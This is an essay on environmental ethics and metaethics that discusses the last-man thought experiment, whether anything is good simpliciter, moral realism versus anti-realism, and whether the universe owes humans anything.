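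The Routleys saw this and changed the story so that the wilderness contains no sentient creatures and the last people are the only animals left. They also imagined a world that was rich in plants but had never had any animals, and said it was a fine world. Anyone who agrees has to reject both Ross's claim about universes without minds and the view that only the experiences of sentient beings have value.

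But people who are sure about the deer may be less sure about the plants. In The Ethics Centre's *Thought experiment the last man on earth*, the man also painlessly kills every microbe he finds. This seems to add little to the wrong he does, since people kill microbes whenever they boil water. Lamb suspects that even the most ardent environmentalists would find it peculiar to attribute intrinsic value to the molten rock inside the earth.

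Moore was arguing for the value of beauty, whereas Routley's last man is supposed to show the value of living things. Rock makes the two examples hard to combine, because Moore's beautiful world includes the moon, which is lifeless rock. Someone who would save a magnificent but lifeless canyon agrees with Moore, and someone who would save a drab bog full of life agrees with the Routleys. A person who would save neither can still think that the last man should have spared the deer.

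### Is somebody watching after all?

A common objection to all these cases is that nobody can really imagine a world without an observer. To picture the sunset, you have to picture it from somewhere, which puts a viewer in the scene.

This objection confuses what someone imagines with the act of imagining it. A man planning his funeral can imagine the chapel full of his friends without imagining himself alive among them. In the same way, a reader can imagine Moore's mountains without putting anyone on them. A better version of the objection is that imagining mountains is pleasant and imagining filth is not, so readers may mistake their own enjoyment for the value of the scene. One way to check is to suppose that you choose between the two worlds by pressing button A or button B, then immediately forget your choice. If you stop caring which button you press once you stop picturing the scenery,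 then the pleasure of picturing it explained your preference.

Another objection comes from people who think that human attitudes make things valuable. On their view, the last man seems to do no harm, since nobody will be left to value the forest after he dies. But O'Neill's emotivist can approve now of forests that will outlast humanity, just as someone can want great-grandchildren she will never meet to live in a world without poverty. So the emotivist can condemn the last man as consistently as anyone else.

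Robert Elliot, whose work Lamb discusses, made a similar point in 1978. He held that a thing has value only if someone values it at some time, though not necessarily while the thing exists. Elliot even found a form of utilitarianism that could condemn the last man. If Routley wanted in 1978 for stands of mountain ash to still exist in 2078, then on a theory that counts satisfied preferences, this was a reason to value their survival, whether or not he would be alive to feel satisfied. Routley didn't want an argument based on human preferences. He had already complained that the blue whale's survival shouldn't depend on "what humans know or what they see on television".

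According to Lamb, the examples rule out the view that a world can contain value only if it also contains a valuer. If the plant world is a fine one, that view is false. But the examples don't rule out the view that things in an imagined world are valuable only if someone in the actual world values them, because in every example someone in the actual world does, whether Moore, Routley or the reader. The Routleys thought a merely possible valuer would be enough, so a thing could be valuable even if nobody ever actually valued it. Lamb thinks their theory fits the examples but doesn't follow from them.

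No thought experiment can remove the person carrying it out. People can use one to work out whether they think an unseen forest is valuable, which is a question about what has value. They can't use it to work out whether the forest would still have been valuable if there had never been any people, or other valuers, to think so, because that depends on where value comes from.

One can also explain the value of the unseen world by imagining visitors. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher held that an unseen sunset has aesthetic value because anyone who was there could enjoy it. In 1973, Routley had tentatively suggested a similar rule, which would forbid acts that would harm other people if those people were placed in the environment. The Routleys later described this kind of view as a disguised belief in intrinsic value. Lamb disagrees, because under such a view a thing's value still depends on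 what it would do for people, even if the people don't exist. The last man might then have to spare much less. Rescher's principle would not protect a mosquito-ridden swamp that would make any visitor miserable, although the swamp is full of living things.

### Is it the man we object to?

Perhaps people condemn the last man for his character. Someone who spends his final days killing everything he can reach seems hateful, or at least badly disturbed, and one can think so without believing that the world he leaves behind is worse.

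In Routley's "last people" example, the many people still alive know that radiation has left them unable to reproduce. They humanely kill every wild animal, empty the seas of fish, farm all the arable land and replace the remaining forests with quarries and plantations. They may be meeting reasonable needs, following what they believe is the way to salvation, or just keeping busy so as not to worry about their extinction. Routley thinks they behave badly all the same. Lamb notes that Callicott's retelling has them act out of bitterness, which spoils the example, since Routley gave them decent motives on purpose. Those motives also make the case harder to judge, because the forest's value for its own sake has to outweigh what the last people get out of cutting it down.

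In another of the Routleys' examples, a tribe holds a place sacred and has covered the walls of a cave there with paintings. Many outsiders would protect the place for the sake of the tribe and the art, but if the tribe died out and the paintings were lost, these outsiders would see no objection to digging up the uranium underneath. The tribe believes that the duty to the place would still exist. Lamb observes that this example relies on sympathy with the tribe, while the last people example relies on dislike of the last people. The tribe example shows that people can believe in such a duty without being angry at anybody, but it does not show that the duty exists.

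O'Neill thinks we should look at the last man's character. Living things have goods of their own, since they can flourish or suffer damage, and the best human life includes caring about those goods for their own sake. The last man's vandalism shows that he is living a worse life than a human being could. O'Neill compares this to friendship. Having friends is part of a good life, but a person who looks after her friends only to have a good life isn't much of a friend. Likewise, caring about forests can be part of a good human life only for someone who cares about them for their own sake.

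This explanation is attractive, but the fault in the last man's character still seems to depend on something about the trees that he failed to respond to. If he had spent his final days crushing gravel, most people would think him odd rather than wicked. To explain why destroying trees is worse, one has to mention something about them, such as O'Neill's point that trees, unlike gravel, can flourish.

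We can also leave character out of the example. Suppose the last person on earth dies peacefully, and a year later an asteroid either sterilizes the planet or narrowly misses it. No one is to blame if it hits. If deer are still alive, it is natural to hope that the asteroid misses. If only mosses and ferns are left, some people will still hope it misses, but indifference is much more tempting.

### A good what?

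All of these cases are about whether it would be good, or better, for some world to exist. Some philosophers think that question is defective, because nothing is ever good simpliciter. Peter Geach gave the best-known argument for this in *Good and Evil* (1956). He distinguished two kinds of adjective. He called "red" in "a red book" predicative, because the phrase splits into two claims, that the thing is a book and that it is red. "Big" in "a big flea" is attributive, because the phrase doesn't split this way. If it did, a big flea would be a big animal, since fleas are animals.

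Geach argued that "good" and "bad" are always attributive, so to know whether a thing is good, you have to know what kind of thing it is supposed to be a good example of. Suppose you can tell that a distant object is red, and a sharp-eyed, color-blind friend can tell that it is a car. Together you know that it is a red car. But you could not learn that it is a good car by combining one person's information that it is good with another's that it is a car. When "good" or "bad" appears without a noun, the context has to supply one.

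Geach thinks the word "event" is too empty to supply a standard of goodness, so it is senseless to ask whether an event was good, or whether something was a good thing to happen. Caesar's murder was a bad thing to happen to a living organism, but a good fate for a man who wanted people to worship him as a god. Geach sees no further question about whether it was a good or bad event. If he is right, it seems just as senseless to ask whether it would be good for Moore's beautiful world to exist, since "world" is hardly more informative than "event".

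Pigden, in *Geach on 'Good'*, replies with the example of a nuclear missile. Someone can think it is an excellent missile, accurate and reliable, and also think it is bad, or even evil in the highest degree. She doesn't mean it is bad as a missile. She could hardly mean it is a bad artifact either, because "artifact" either sets no standard of goodness, like "event", or suggests a standard of efficiency, which the missile meets. She seems to mean simply that it is bad, and people have no trouble understanding her.

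Geach's test with the car shows at most that "good" is attributive when it stands next to a noun like "car". Some words are attributive in some uses but not in others. As Peters notes, even "red" is attributive in "red herring", since a misleading point in an argument is neither red nor a herring. Geach objected to the idea that "good" has two uses because other languages have words that work much like it, which would be a strange coincidence if the two uses were unrelated. Pigden answers that in both uses, a good thing meets some requirement. A good knife does what people require of knives, and a thing that is simply good is the sort of thing that ought to exist.

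Pigden defends only part of Moore's view. He thinks Moore's idea of goodness makes sense, as does the idea of phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things gave off. But he doesn't believe that anything has this kind of goodness. His defense therefore supports the claim that Moore's question is meaningful, but not that the answer is yes.

Judith Jarvis Thomson went beyond a complaint about grammar and said that "there is no such thing as goodness". Tucker (2017), in *Simply Good*, agrees that the generic goodness she attacks is incoherent, but argues that Moore had a different goodness in mind. Cosker-Rowland's *In defence of good simpliciter* starts from the view that we should accept goodness simpliciter unless there is a good argument against it, and argues that Geach, Thomson and the other skeptics have not supplied one. Rejecting goodness simpliciter would also cause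 problems outside ethics. Byrne mentions the old problem of why knowledge is better than a belief that merely happens to be true. Philosophers often state this as a problem about what is better simpliciter, which makes no sense if nothing is good simpliciter.

### Kraut's objection

Richard Kraut's *Against Absolute Goodness* (2011) is harder to answer, because Kraut grants that "good, period" is meaningful. He also compares it to phlogiston, and thinks we don't need it because other ideas serve its purpose better. As Arpaly (2013) explains in a review, Kraut thinks a thing can be good for someone or good of its kind, and that there is no other kind of goodness. He considers both kinds objective, so something can be bad for you whatever anyone thinks, and not just as a means to something else.

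If you are in agony, the pain is bad for you, and that is already a good reason to stop it. A believer in goodness simpliciter says that the pain is also bad, period. Kraut asks what this second kind of badness adds, since it doesn't seem to double the reason for fetching a painkiller. He calls this the problem of double value.

Kraut also thinks that believing in absolute goodness can make people worse. He imagines a mother who thinks that mathematical knowledge is good, although she doesn't believe it is good for anyone. She teaches her talented son mathematics without considering whether it will do him any good. He finds her chilly. Arpaly suspects that the example works only because people expect mothers to be devoted to their children in particular. If the mother sat alone proving theorems because she thought mathematics was worth doing, she wouldn't be obviously chilly. Francesco Orsi,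 in *How to Be a Friend of Absolute Goodness* (2013), also argues that acting for the sake of absolute value need not be impersonal in this way.

Surprisingly, Kraut doesn't deny that the beautiful one of Moore's two worlds is better. He says that one world can be better than another without having more of a property called goodness, much as one box can be larger than another without having more of a property called largeness. Arpaly finds the comparison confusing. If the beautiful world can be better without being better for anyone or better of its kind, Kraut seems to have accepted something very like what he set out to reject. Arpaly prefers another of Kraut's suggestions, that "this world is better" means only that we have overwhelming reason to bring it about rather than the other. Moore's question then becomes whether we have any reason to choose a beautiful world that nobody will ever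 see, and people who were unsure about the original question will probably be unsure about this one too.

### What is left if nothing is simply good

If Kraut is right that there is no goodness simpliciter, the fawn's pain is still bad, because it is bad for the fawn. Kraut applies "good for" to any creature whose well-being it makes sense to talk about, and he counts death as a harm to a mouse, though a smaller harm than to a person, who usually has more to lose. So giving up goodness simpliciter doesn't mean that only human interests count. Much could be good or bad for the deer in a forest even if there were no people anywhere.

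A world with no one in it could also contain things that were good for plants, in the way that mild winters are good for greenfly. O'Neill extends this to groups. What is good for an ant colony may involve the deaths of most of its ants, and being eaten is bad for a rabbit but can help keep an ecosystem healthy. Even Geach could allow that a tree nobody will ever see has good roots, since the noun "root" supplies a standard for what counts as a good one.

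As with the greenfly, facts about what is good for things don't settle which of those things matter. Some conditions are good for dictatorships and others for the AIDS virus, but O'Neill denies that these goods should count even a little. Arpaly presses Kraut on the same point, asking in what sense it is good that people flourish when it hardly matters whether crabgrass does. Someone who believes in goodness simpliciter can say that a person's flourishing is good, period, and that crabgrass's isn't. Kraut could say that we have reason to help people flourish, but then he has to explain why we have no reason to help crabgrass flourish.

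It also becomes harder to compare worlds that have different inhabitants, or none. Life in the forest may be good for the deer that live there, but if the forest had never existed, there would have been no deer for whom that was worse. So it isn't clear how Kraut can say that a world of contented deer is better than a world of bare rock, except by saying that there is more reason to bring it about. Moore doesn't have this problem, because he thought that when we call something "good for" a being, we can only mean that it is simply good and that it occurs in that being's life. For him, contented deer make the world better in the same way as contented people do, and bare rock adds nothing unless it is beautiful.

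## Are some things valuable whatever anyone thinks of them?

Moore and Ross disagreed about whether a world without minds could contain anything good, but both thought that good things would stay good even if everybody denied it. Many philosophers reject that claim, but most of them still think it is bad when a fawn burns. We can compare these philosophers' theories by looking at what each implies about the sentence "The animal's pain is bad."

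### Six theories of one sentence

Moral realists who care about animals think the sentence is true and would be true whatever anyone thought. They disagree about what sort of fact it states. Naturalists think badness is a natural property, one that can cause things and that scientists could in principle study. In the simplest version, badness just is suffering, much as water is H2O. *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street, 2006) notes that some naturalists doubt whether anyone will ever work out exactly which natural property it is. Non-naturalists think badness isn't a natural property and doesn't cause anything. On their view, a scientist could record everything about the fawn's nerves, behavior and feelings and still leave out the fact that its pain is bad.

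Error theorists think people who say the sentence are trying to state a fact, but what they say is untrue because nothing is really bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to an atheist's view of religious claims. J. L. Mackie, who coined the term "error theory" in 1977, thought ordinary people are realists and that they are wrong. An error theorist also thinks "It's fine to let the fawn suffer" is untrue, and she can hate the fawn's pain as much as anyone and try to put out the fire.

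Expressivists think a sentence such as "The animal's pain is bad" mainly expresses an attitude. A. J. Ayer, an early and blunt expressivist, thought that "Stealing money is wrong" states no more than "Stealing money!!" said in a disapproving tone. But people also say things like "If the animal's pain is bad, then prolonging it is bad." A person can say that without disapproving of anything, yet together with "The animal's pain is bad" it entails that prolonging the pain is bad. It is hard to see how an expression of disapproval could be a premise in that argument. Simon Blackburn's "quasi-realism" starts from attitudes and tries to justify calling moral sentences true, or even saying that they state facts. The more it succeeds, the harder it is to say how quasi-realism differs from realism.

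Constructivists think the sentence can be true, but only because valuers' attitudes or reasoning commit them to it. Korsgaard's version, set out in *The Sources of Normativity*, follows Kant. If you decide to learn the cello, you treat learning it as worthwhile. Korsgaard thinks it is worthwhile only because it matters to you, so you must already be treating yourself, a being who can choose ends for reasons, as someone who matters. She argues that reasons are not private, so you have to treat other people as mattering too. She later extended the argument to animals. When you avoid pain or look for food, you treat the good of a creature for whom things can go well or badly as worth pursuing, and a fawn is such a creature too. If she is right, anyone who acts for reasons is committed to the sentence about the fawn, even if they feel nothing for deer.

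The hard step is from yourself to others. An egoist can admit that he matters to himself and that you matter to yourself, but still ask why your mattering to yourself should give him a reason to do anything.

Street's constructivism is closer to David Hume's view that values start from what people happen to care about. In one theory she uses as an example, something is a reason for you if you would judge it to be one in "reflective equilibrium", that is, after testing your value judgments against each other and against the facts until they fit together. Most people who did this would probably still think the fawn's pain was bad. But someone who started with very different attitudes might end up with a consistent set of values in which deer did not matter.

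Of these anti-realists, only error theorists think that nothing is really good or bad, and even they can care about things. Neither realism nor anti-realism settles whether deer matter, since an anti-realist can care about deer and a realist can think that only human flourishing is good.

### Do people already believe in objective values?

A common argument for realism starts from what people seem to know:

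1. It seems to people that some moral claims are true whatever anybody thinks of them.
2. It is reasonable to believe that things are as they seem, unless there is a good reason not to.
3. So it is reasonable to believe that some moral claims are true whatever anybody thinks of them, unless there is a good reason not to.

The argument needs the claim that some things are valuable whatever anybody thinks of them. It isn't enough that people know some moral truths, because they can also know a diamond's price, which depends on people. How things seem can also be poor evidence. Many people expect a ball that shoots out of a curved tube to keep curving, but physicists don't treat that expectation as evidence against Newton's laws.

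The first premise isn't obviously true, either. As the Stanford Encyclopedia points out, people happily take an expert's word about plate tectonics but are uncomfortable adopting a moral view because an expert holds it. That would be odd if they thought of morality as one more body of facts to discover.

Philosophers lean toward moral realism. Bourget and Chalmers's *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey* summarizes the views of 1785 English-speaking philosophers. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 62 percent of those who answered the question accepted or leaned toward moral realism, and 26 percent accepted or leaned toward anti-realism. Of the 1024 who answered a more detailed question, 32 percent favored naturalist realism, 27 percent non-naturalism, 21 percent constructivism, 11 percent expressivism and 5 percent error theory. Respondents could choose more than one. They were more evenly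 split about whether nature matters apart from humans, with 51 percent favoring a non-anthropocentric environmental ethics and 42 percent an anthropocentric one. On beauty, 44 percent called aesthetic value objective and 41 percent subjective.

But the argument is about how morality seems to everybody, not just to philosophers. Psychologists have usually studied this by describing a moral disagreement and asking people whether one side must be mistaken. In *Moral objectivism across the lifespan* (2016), James Beebe and David Sackris found that people treated ethical statements as almost as objective as statements of physical fact, and as much more objective than statements of taste. In other studies, answers depended heavily on the topic. *The meta-ethical significance of experiments about folk moral objectivism* (Hopster 2019) reports that Americans tend to give less objectivist answers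 about controversial issues such as abortion. People are also more willing to say that both sides can be right when the sides come from different cultures. Many psychologists have concluded that most people are realists about some moral issues and not about others.

These answers are a flawed measure of belief in objective values. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, which cites Hopster, many of the studies seem instead to have measured absolutism, the view that the truth of a moral claim doesn't vary from one person or group to another. Suppose right and wrong depend on what a single ideal observer would approve of. Then if two people disagree about whether to save the fawn, one of them must be mistaken, even though the truth depends on somebody's attitude. A relativist can also be a realist. Someone might think that members of different castes have different duties, and that the universe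 is this way whatever anyone thinks.

Many participants may not have understood the question. In *Misunderstanding Metaethics*, Bush and Moss (2020) reexamined a well-known study in which people had explained why they thought someone else disagreed with them. People clearly attributed the disagreement to a difference in moral attitudes, as the researchers had intended, in only about 41 percent of the explanations. In 44 percent, they seemed to have something else in mind. For example, one participant was told that someone saw nothing wrong with firing a gun into a crowded street, and suggested that this person might be thinking of protecting people from a threat.

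Pölzler and Wright (2019), in *Anti-Realist Pluralism*, tried to do better by explaining the philosophical positions, testing whether people understood them and offering each as a possible answer. They analyzed responses from 117 people, who were either online workers or students at an American college. Anti-realist answers made up 77 percent of responses to questions about morality in general and nearly 90 percent of responses to questions about particular issues. Most of these answers made moral truth depend on what a culture or an individual believes. But most questions offered more anti-realist answers than realist ones, which would skew the results if people guessed, and only 35 percent of the students sorted all the practice sentences correctly on the first try. Still, *Moral progress, knowledge and error* asked different questions and also found that most people did not believe in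 objective moral knowledge. The same was true of a separate sample of philosophers and philosophy students, which is hard to reconcile with the PhilPapers figures.

So nobody has shown that most people experience morality as objective. Realists need an argument that doesn't depend on it.

### The argument from agony

Derek Parfit, a British philosopher who defended non-naturalist realism, thought that agony provided one:

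1. Everyone has a reason to want to avoid future agony.
2. If all reasons came from people's attitudes, then a person who didn't care about his future agony, and still wouldn't care after thinking it through with all the facts, would have no such reason.
3. So not all reasons come from people's attitudes.

Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way unless they will happen on a Tuesday. On Monday he would choose agony tomorrow over a mild headache on Wednesday, even though he knows that when Tuesday comes he will hate the agony as much as anybody would. Most people think he is making a mistake, and a realist can easily say so. On a view like Street's, he is not making a mistake if his attitudes really are consistent. Street has defended that answer in later work, arguing that it seems less strange once we imagine such a person in detail.

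Even if Parfit is right, his argument is about a man's own pain. *Morality is objective*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, further claims that if there are any reasons to care about things regardless of what we do care about, then moral realism is almost certainly true. That inference is too hasty, because an egoist could accept that he has such a reason to avoid his own agony but deny that he has any reason to help the fawn.

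In her 2006 paper, Street presents realists with a dilemma about what pain is. Some patients report that after taking certain drugs they feel the same sensation as before but no longer mind it. Suppose that sensation is still pain. Then we can imagine another drug that makes a patient with a broken leg enjoy it. A realist who says that pain is always bad for the person who has it would have to say that the sensation is bad for this patient and that he is wrong to like it, which isn't very plausible. Suppose instead that a sensation counts as pain only if the creature that has it dislikes it. Then it is plausible that pain is always bad, but its badness depends on the creature's attitude.

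Realists can reply that the dislike is part of the pain, and so part of what is being judged. Street accepts a similar point about Hitler, who wouldn't have been depraved if he had valued peace, and she doesn't count that against realism. But she would still ask how we know that pain is bad whatever anyone thinks about it, and her evolutionary argument is meant to show that realists have no good answer.

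### Mackie's two arguments

Mackie called one of his arguments the argument from queerness, using "queer" to mean strange. It goes roughly like this:

1. Moral claims imply that people have reasons to act that don't depend on what they want.
2. There are no such reasons.
3. So moral claims are untrue.

A man might enjoy watching a fawn burn and want nothing that saving it would get him. If its pain gives him a reason to save it anyway, that is an odd sort of fact, since a fact like a tree's weight doesn't require anyone to do anything. Mackie thought objective values would need "to-be-pursuedness" built into them, and that nothing we know about the natural world suggests anything has this feature.

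A naturalist who thinks badness is just suffering doesn't believe in anything odd, since suffering certainly exists. But she has to explain why the man should care about it. If she says he has no reason to, Mackie would reply that she is no longer talking about morality.

People who reject the first premise think morality can survive without such reasons. People once assumed that motion was absolute, and when they learned that things move only relative to other things, they did not conclude that nothing moves. Perhaps moral claims can likewise be true relative to some set of standards or concerns, even if the people who make them assume they are true absolutely. The philosopher David Lewis thought that Mackie was right strictly speaking, but that values do exist if we speak more loosely. He said the choice between these ways of speaking was "mainly a matter of temperament".

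The second premise needs more support than the complaint that such reasons would be strange, since plenty of strange things exist. Mackie's followers usually support it with a theory that all reasons for action depend on a person's own ends. Parfit's man is a problem for that theory because he seems to have a reason to avoid agony on Tuesday whatever his ends are.

Mackie's other argument starts from the fact that moral codes vary a great deal between societies and periods. Mackie thought the best explanation was that people come to approve of the way of life they already have. For example, they approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, not the other way around. He found this more likely than the alternative, that there are objective values and most societies have perceived them very badly. Mackie knew that scientists disagree too, but he thought they do so because they draw different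 conclusions from inadequate evidence, and he didn't think this explained moral disagreements.

Some moral disagreements come from disagreements about facts. Two people who argue about angling may agree that pain is bad but disagree about whether fish feel it. In the PhilPapers survey, 65 percent of respondents thought that some fish are conscious and 15 percent thought that none are. Other disagreements arise because people apply the same principle in different circumstances. Mackie replied that people usually make moral judgments by reacting to particular things, not by applying general principles, and that their reactions differ.

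This argument seems weak against the claim that agony is bad, which hardly any society has denied. It is stronger against claims about whose agony matters, since people have long disagreed about slaves, foreigners and animals, often while agreeing about how much these groups suffered. A realist has to say that many of those people were mistaken, and it would help if she could explain why. Self-interest is one plausible explanation, because slave owners and people who eat meat both have something to lose by accepting that the suffering matters.

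### Street's Darwinian dilemma

Even if there are objective values, it may be hard to explain how anybody could know about them. Street begins with the fact that people could have valued almost anything. They could have thought that the death of their children was good, or that they had a reason to scream at anything purple. Instead, people in nearly every society think that they should survive, look after their children and return favors. Ancestors who valued these things left more descendants. Street thinks that people inherit crude tendencies, which chimpanzees partly share, rather than complete moral judgments, and that these tendencies have a large influence on the judgments they make. If we had evolved more like lions, males might often have felt that they should kill another male's offspring.

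Her argument can be put like this:

1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value.
2. If there are truths about value that hold whatever anyone's attitudes are, then either selection pushed our ancestors toward those truths or it didn't.
3. If it didn't, most of our value judgments are probably wrong.
4. The claim that it did is bad science.
5. So a realist has to accept either that most of our value judgments are probably wrong or a bad scientific theory.

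To support the third premise, Street compares a realist to someone who sets out for Bermuda and lets the wind and tides carry her boat. She might get there, but only by luck. The natural reply is that people can correct their values by thinking about them. Street answers that people can only test a value judgment against other value judgments. If selection has distorted all of them, then reflection uses some distorted judgments to correct others.

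The fourth premise is about whether recognizing truths about value helped our ancestors survive. Noticing a fire helps because fires burn you. But a non-naturalist's truths about value can't injure anyone, so it isn't clear how noticing them would have helped. Street thinks there is a simpler explanation for our value judgments. People who thought they should feed their children fed them, and so had more surviving children, whether or not the thought was true. This also explains tendencies we now think are mistaken, such as treating outsiders worse. The theory that selection favored true judgments doesn't explain those.

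Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to that theory fail. Other realists say that moral insight is a by-product of general intelligence, like our ability to do astrophysics, which didn't evolve because it helped our ancestors have more children. Street replies that the ability to recognize independent truths about value would have to be highly specialized, and that it would be amazing luck if it had arisen by accident. But astrophysics is specialized too, and it grew out of more basic abilities to find out about the physical world. Realists still have to explain which basic ability could have grown into moral insight. General reasoning is the obvious candidate, but Street thinks it needs some correct value judgments to start from.

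David Enoch, another realist, offers a reply that doesn't require selection to have favored moral insight. He assumes that survival is usually good. If it is, then selection made our ancestors value things that really were good, because it made them value whatever helped them survive. The match between what they valued and what was good is then no coincidence, even though nobody had to perceive any goodness. One objection is that Enoch relies on a value judgment to show that we can trust our value judgments. He can answer that we can't check any of our abilities without relying on some of them, as when we use our eyes to find out how well eyes work.

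This reply seems to show that a realist's values can be consistent with what she knows about evolution, but it would not help her find out whether those values are correct. Intelligent lions who assumed that it is good for a male's own cubs to replace his rival's could use the same reasoning to conclude, with equal confidence, that selection had led them to the truth.

Philosophers have made newer attempts to avoid the dilemma. According to *Reason monolithism* (2023), T. M. Scanlon's kind of realism escapes Street's version of the argument because it doesn't need natural selection to have tracked anything, but it faces another version.

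The dilemma also threatens some value judgments more than others. Selection explains why people care about their own children much more easily than it explains why they think the pain of a fawn they will never meet is bad. Peter Singer and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek similarly think that reason, not selection, best explains the belief that a stranger's good matters as much as one's own. Street can reply that people reached that belief by reflecting on cruder sympathies that selection did produce. Even so, someone who wants to keep only the judgments that evolution can't easily explain away has more reason to give up favoring humans than to give up caring about the fawn.

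### Reasons for belief

A realist can also answer Mackie and Street by pointing to reasons for belief. If an X-ray shows that your leg is broken, you have a reason to believe that it is broken, and that reason doesn't seem to depend on what you want. If reasons of this kind are too strange to exist, then we have no reason to believe anything, including that they are too strange to exist. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street’s Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), a Harvard course handout, describes a common response to Street, that if her argument works against realism about reasons for action, it also works against realism about reasons for belief, and denying the latter kind of realism is "crazy talk".

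Street doesn't find it crazy, and says in a footnote that she thinks her argument can be extended to reasons for belief. Others, such as the error theorist Richard Joyce, think the two kinds of reason are different enough for a person to be a realist about one and not the other. Someone could say that the X-ray makes it very likely that your leg is broken, but that this is a fact about likelihood and doesn't require anyone to do anything. They would then have to decide whether you would be making a mistake if you understood the X-ray and still believed that your leg was fine. If you would, then at least one standard applies to you whether you care about it or not, and Mackie can no longer object to moral standards merely because they would apply in that way. This still doesn't show that there are any moral standards of this kind.

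### If nobody minded

Most anti-realists don't have to say that the fawn's pain would stop being bad if everyone stopped caring about burnt deer, though many people reject anti-realism because it seems to imply this.

In *Defending Moral Mind-Independence*, Warenski explains how an expressivist can avoid making wrongness depend on our attitudes. The expressivist must deny both that whatever we disapprove of is wrong and that whatever we don't disapprove of isn't wrong. She can do so because, like O'Neill's emotivist, she judges imagined worlds by the attitudes she has now. She also disapproves of people who decide what is wrong by checking how they feel. Neil Sinclair, whose work Warenski discusses, thinks this disapproval is part of what it is to make moral judgments. He thinks the point of moral talk is to bring people's attitudes and actions into line with each other. Telling you that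 kicking dogs hurts them may give you a reason to agree that it is wrong, but telling you that I disapprove of it doesn't.

Warenski objects to expressivism by describing a man who has slowly become indifferent to the suffering of animals. He knows that torture hurts them. He has thought it over, made no errors of fact or logic, and decided that bullfighting and killing animals for fun are permissible. The expressivist can sincerely say that he is wrong. But if she is asked what makes her principles better than his, she can only appeal to the attitudes she would keep on reflection, and his attitudes would also survive reflection.

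She could appeal instead to standards that any system for coordinating people's attitudes has to meet. Warenski thinks this is in tension with the expressivist's own theory of what moral judgments are. It may not help the fawn either, since people could coordinate while agreeing to ignore deer.

A Humean constructivist can use a similar trick by saying that "bad" refers to whatever our actual attitudes count against. Then the fawn's pain would be bad even if we had all had different attitudes, just as water would still be H2O if we had called it something else. Street points out that this doesn't amount to realism, because other people could do the same with their own attitudes. If they said that the fawn's pain wasn't bad, they wouldn't be contradicting us, because they would mean something different by "bad". Nothing independent of both groups' attitudes would make our use of the word better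 than theirs.

Other anti-realists appeal to what an ideal observer would disapprove of. But it is hard to explain why anyone should care what this observer would think. As the Stanford Encyclopedia notes, an act might be one that drunken Vikings would cheer, and most of us don't take that into account when deciding what to do.

Korsgaard's theory comes closest to giving realists what they want. If her argument works, the indifferent man is wrong by a standard he accepts whenever he does anything for a reason. But if it fails at the step from oneself to others, she can't point to any mistake he has made. Cuneo, a realist, argues that the essences of things can explain the most basic moral facts without reference to anyone's attitudes or reasoning. On a view like that, the nature of pain explains why the man is wrong.

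The fawn would mind its pain even if no human did, and an anti-realist can accept that the pain is bad for the fawn. But unless she follows Korsgaard, she can't say that people who know all this and consistently don't care must be making a mistake. A realist can say so, though that may not make those people any more inclined to help.

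## Does the universe owe humans anything?

People who complain that life has treated them unfairly are sometimes told that the universe owes them nothing. Hardly anyone disagrees. But some people conclude from this that humans don't matter, or that nothing does, and it is much less clear that this conclusion is justified.

Stephen Crane's five-line poem *A Man Said to the Universe* (1899) is the classic statement of the idea that the universe owes humans nothing. A man tells the universe that he exists, and the universe replies that this fact has not created in it "a sense of obligation".

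### A debt with no debtor

If Ana borrows twenty dollars from Ben, she has a duty to repay him, and he has a right to demand the money or release her from the debt. In *Bipolar Obligation*, Darwall (2013) examines duties like this one, which link an agent who has the duty to someone who has a claim on that agent. Other duties are owed to nobody. Perhaps Ana shouldn't burn a great painting she owns, even if burning it would wrong nobody. This duty still requires an agent who is able to burn the painting or leave it alone.

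The universe isn't an agent, so it can't owe anyone anything or refuse to meet an obligation. It owes humans nothing only in the sense that the number five owes them nothing. The universe in Crane's poem, by contrast, understands the man and answers him, so it could have owed him something, which is partly why its answer sounds so cold.

Trisel (2019), in *Why the Indifference of the Universe Is Irrelevant to Life's Meaning*, imagines a woman who is angry at Joan for ignoring her, then learns that a car accident has left Joan in a coma. Trisel thinks that anger at the universe makes no more sense than anger at Joan. Religious believers can agree. Christianity Today's *No, The Universe Doesn't Care About Us* argues that the universe can't love us because it isn't conscious, and offers this as a reason to turn to Jesus.

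Still, people complain that the universe doesn't care, but not that it isn't left-handed. Kahane tries to explain why in *Is the Universe Indifferent?* He doubts that they mainly want more caring, since the complaint would hardly be settled if kind aliens wept over every child who died of cancer. He thinks people are objecting to a mismatch between the world and what is valuable. For example, cells divide according to chemical laws, regardless of whether a tumor would be terrible.

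This mismatch is a real feature of the world, unlike an unpaid debt. But people often reason from the saying itself. They draw at least four conclusions from it, and each needs a further premise:

| Conclusion drawn from "The universe owes humans nothing" | Premise that would make it follow |
|---|---|
| Humans have no guarantee of survival | Only something that owed humans survival could guarantee it |
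| Humans don't matter | Humans matter only if the universe owes them something |
| Nothing matters | Anything matters only if the universe owes somebody something |
| Humans owe one another nothing | People have duties to each other only if the universe has duties to them |

None of these premises is believable. The universe doesn't owe anyone a sunrise, for example, but the sun will rise tomorrow. Some of the conclusions might still be true for other reasons.

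### Nothing rules out the worst

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI, gives a better argument that humans have no guarantee of survival. In *Beyond the Reach of God* (2008), he asks readers to consider the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. A cell with three living neighbors is alive at the next step, a cell with two stays as it was, and every other cell is dead. With these simple rules, a large enough grid can carry out any computation, so in principle it could contain creatures that think and suffer.

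What would happen from a particular starting pattern is a mathematical question, and the answer depends only on the pattern and the rules. If the pattern leads to a tyrant who tortures innocent people for fun and dies happy, then that is what happens, because the rules contain nothing about innocence.

Yudkowsky thinks our universe works like this. He grew up in an Orthodox Jewish family and stopped believing in God, but for years afterward he assumed that human extinction was not allowed. He thinks other atheists make similar assumptions. They may believe that democracy or technology can't lead to anything really terrible, or that the Second World War would have happened even if Hitler had never been born, because so many deaths couldn't depend on one accident of conception. He asks them what would prevent the outcomes they rule out.

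The argument assumes that the laws of nature don't refer to good or bad, and that nothing outside those laws intervenes. If both assumptions are true, nobody can rule out a disaster just because it would be too awful.

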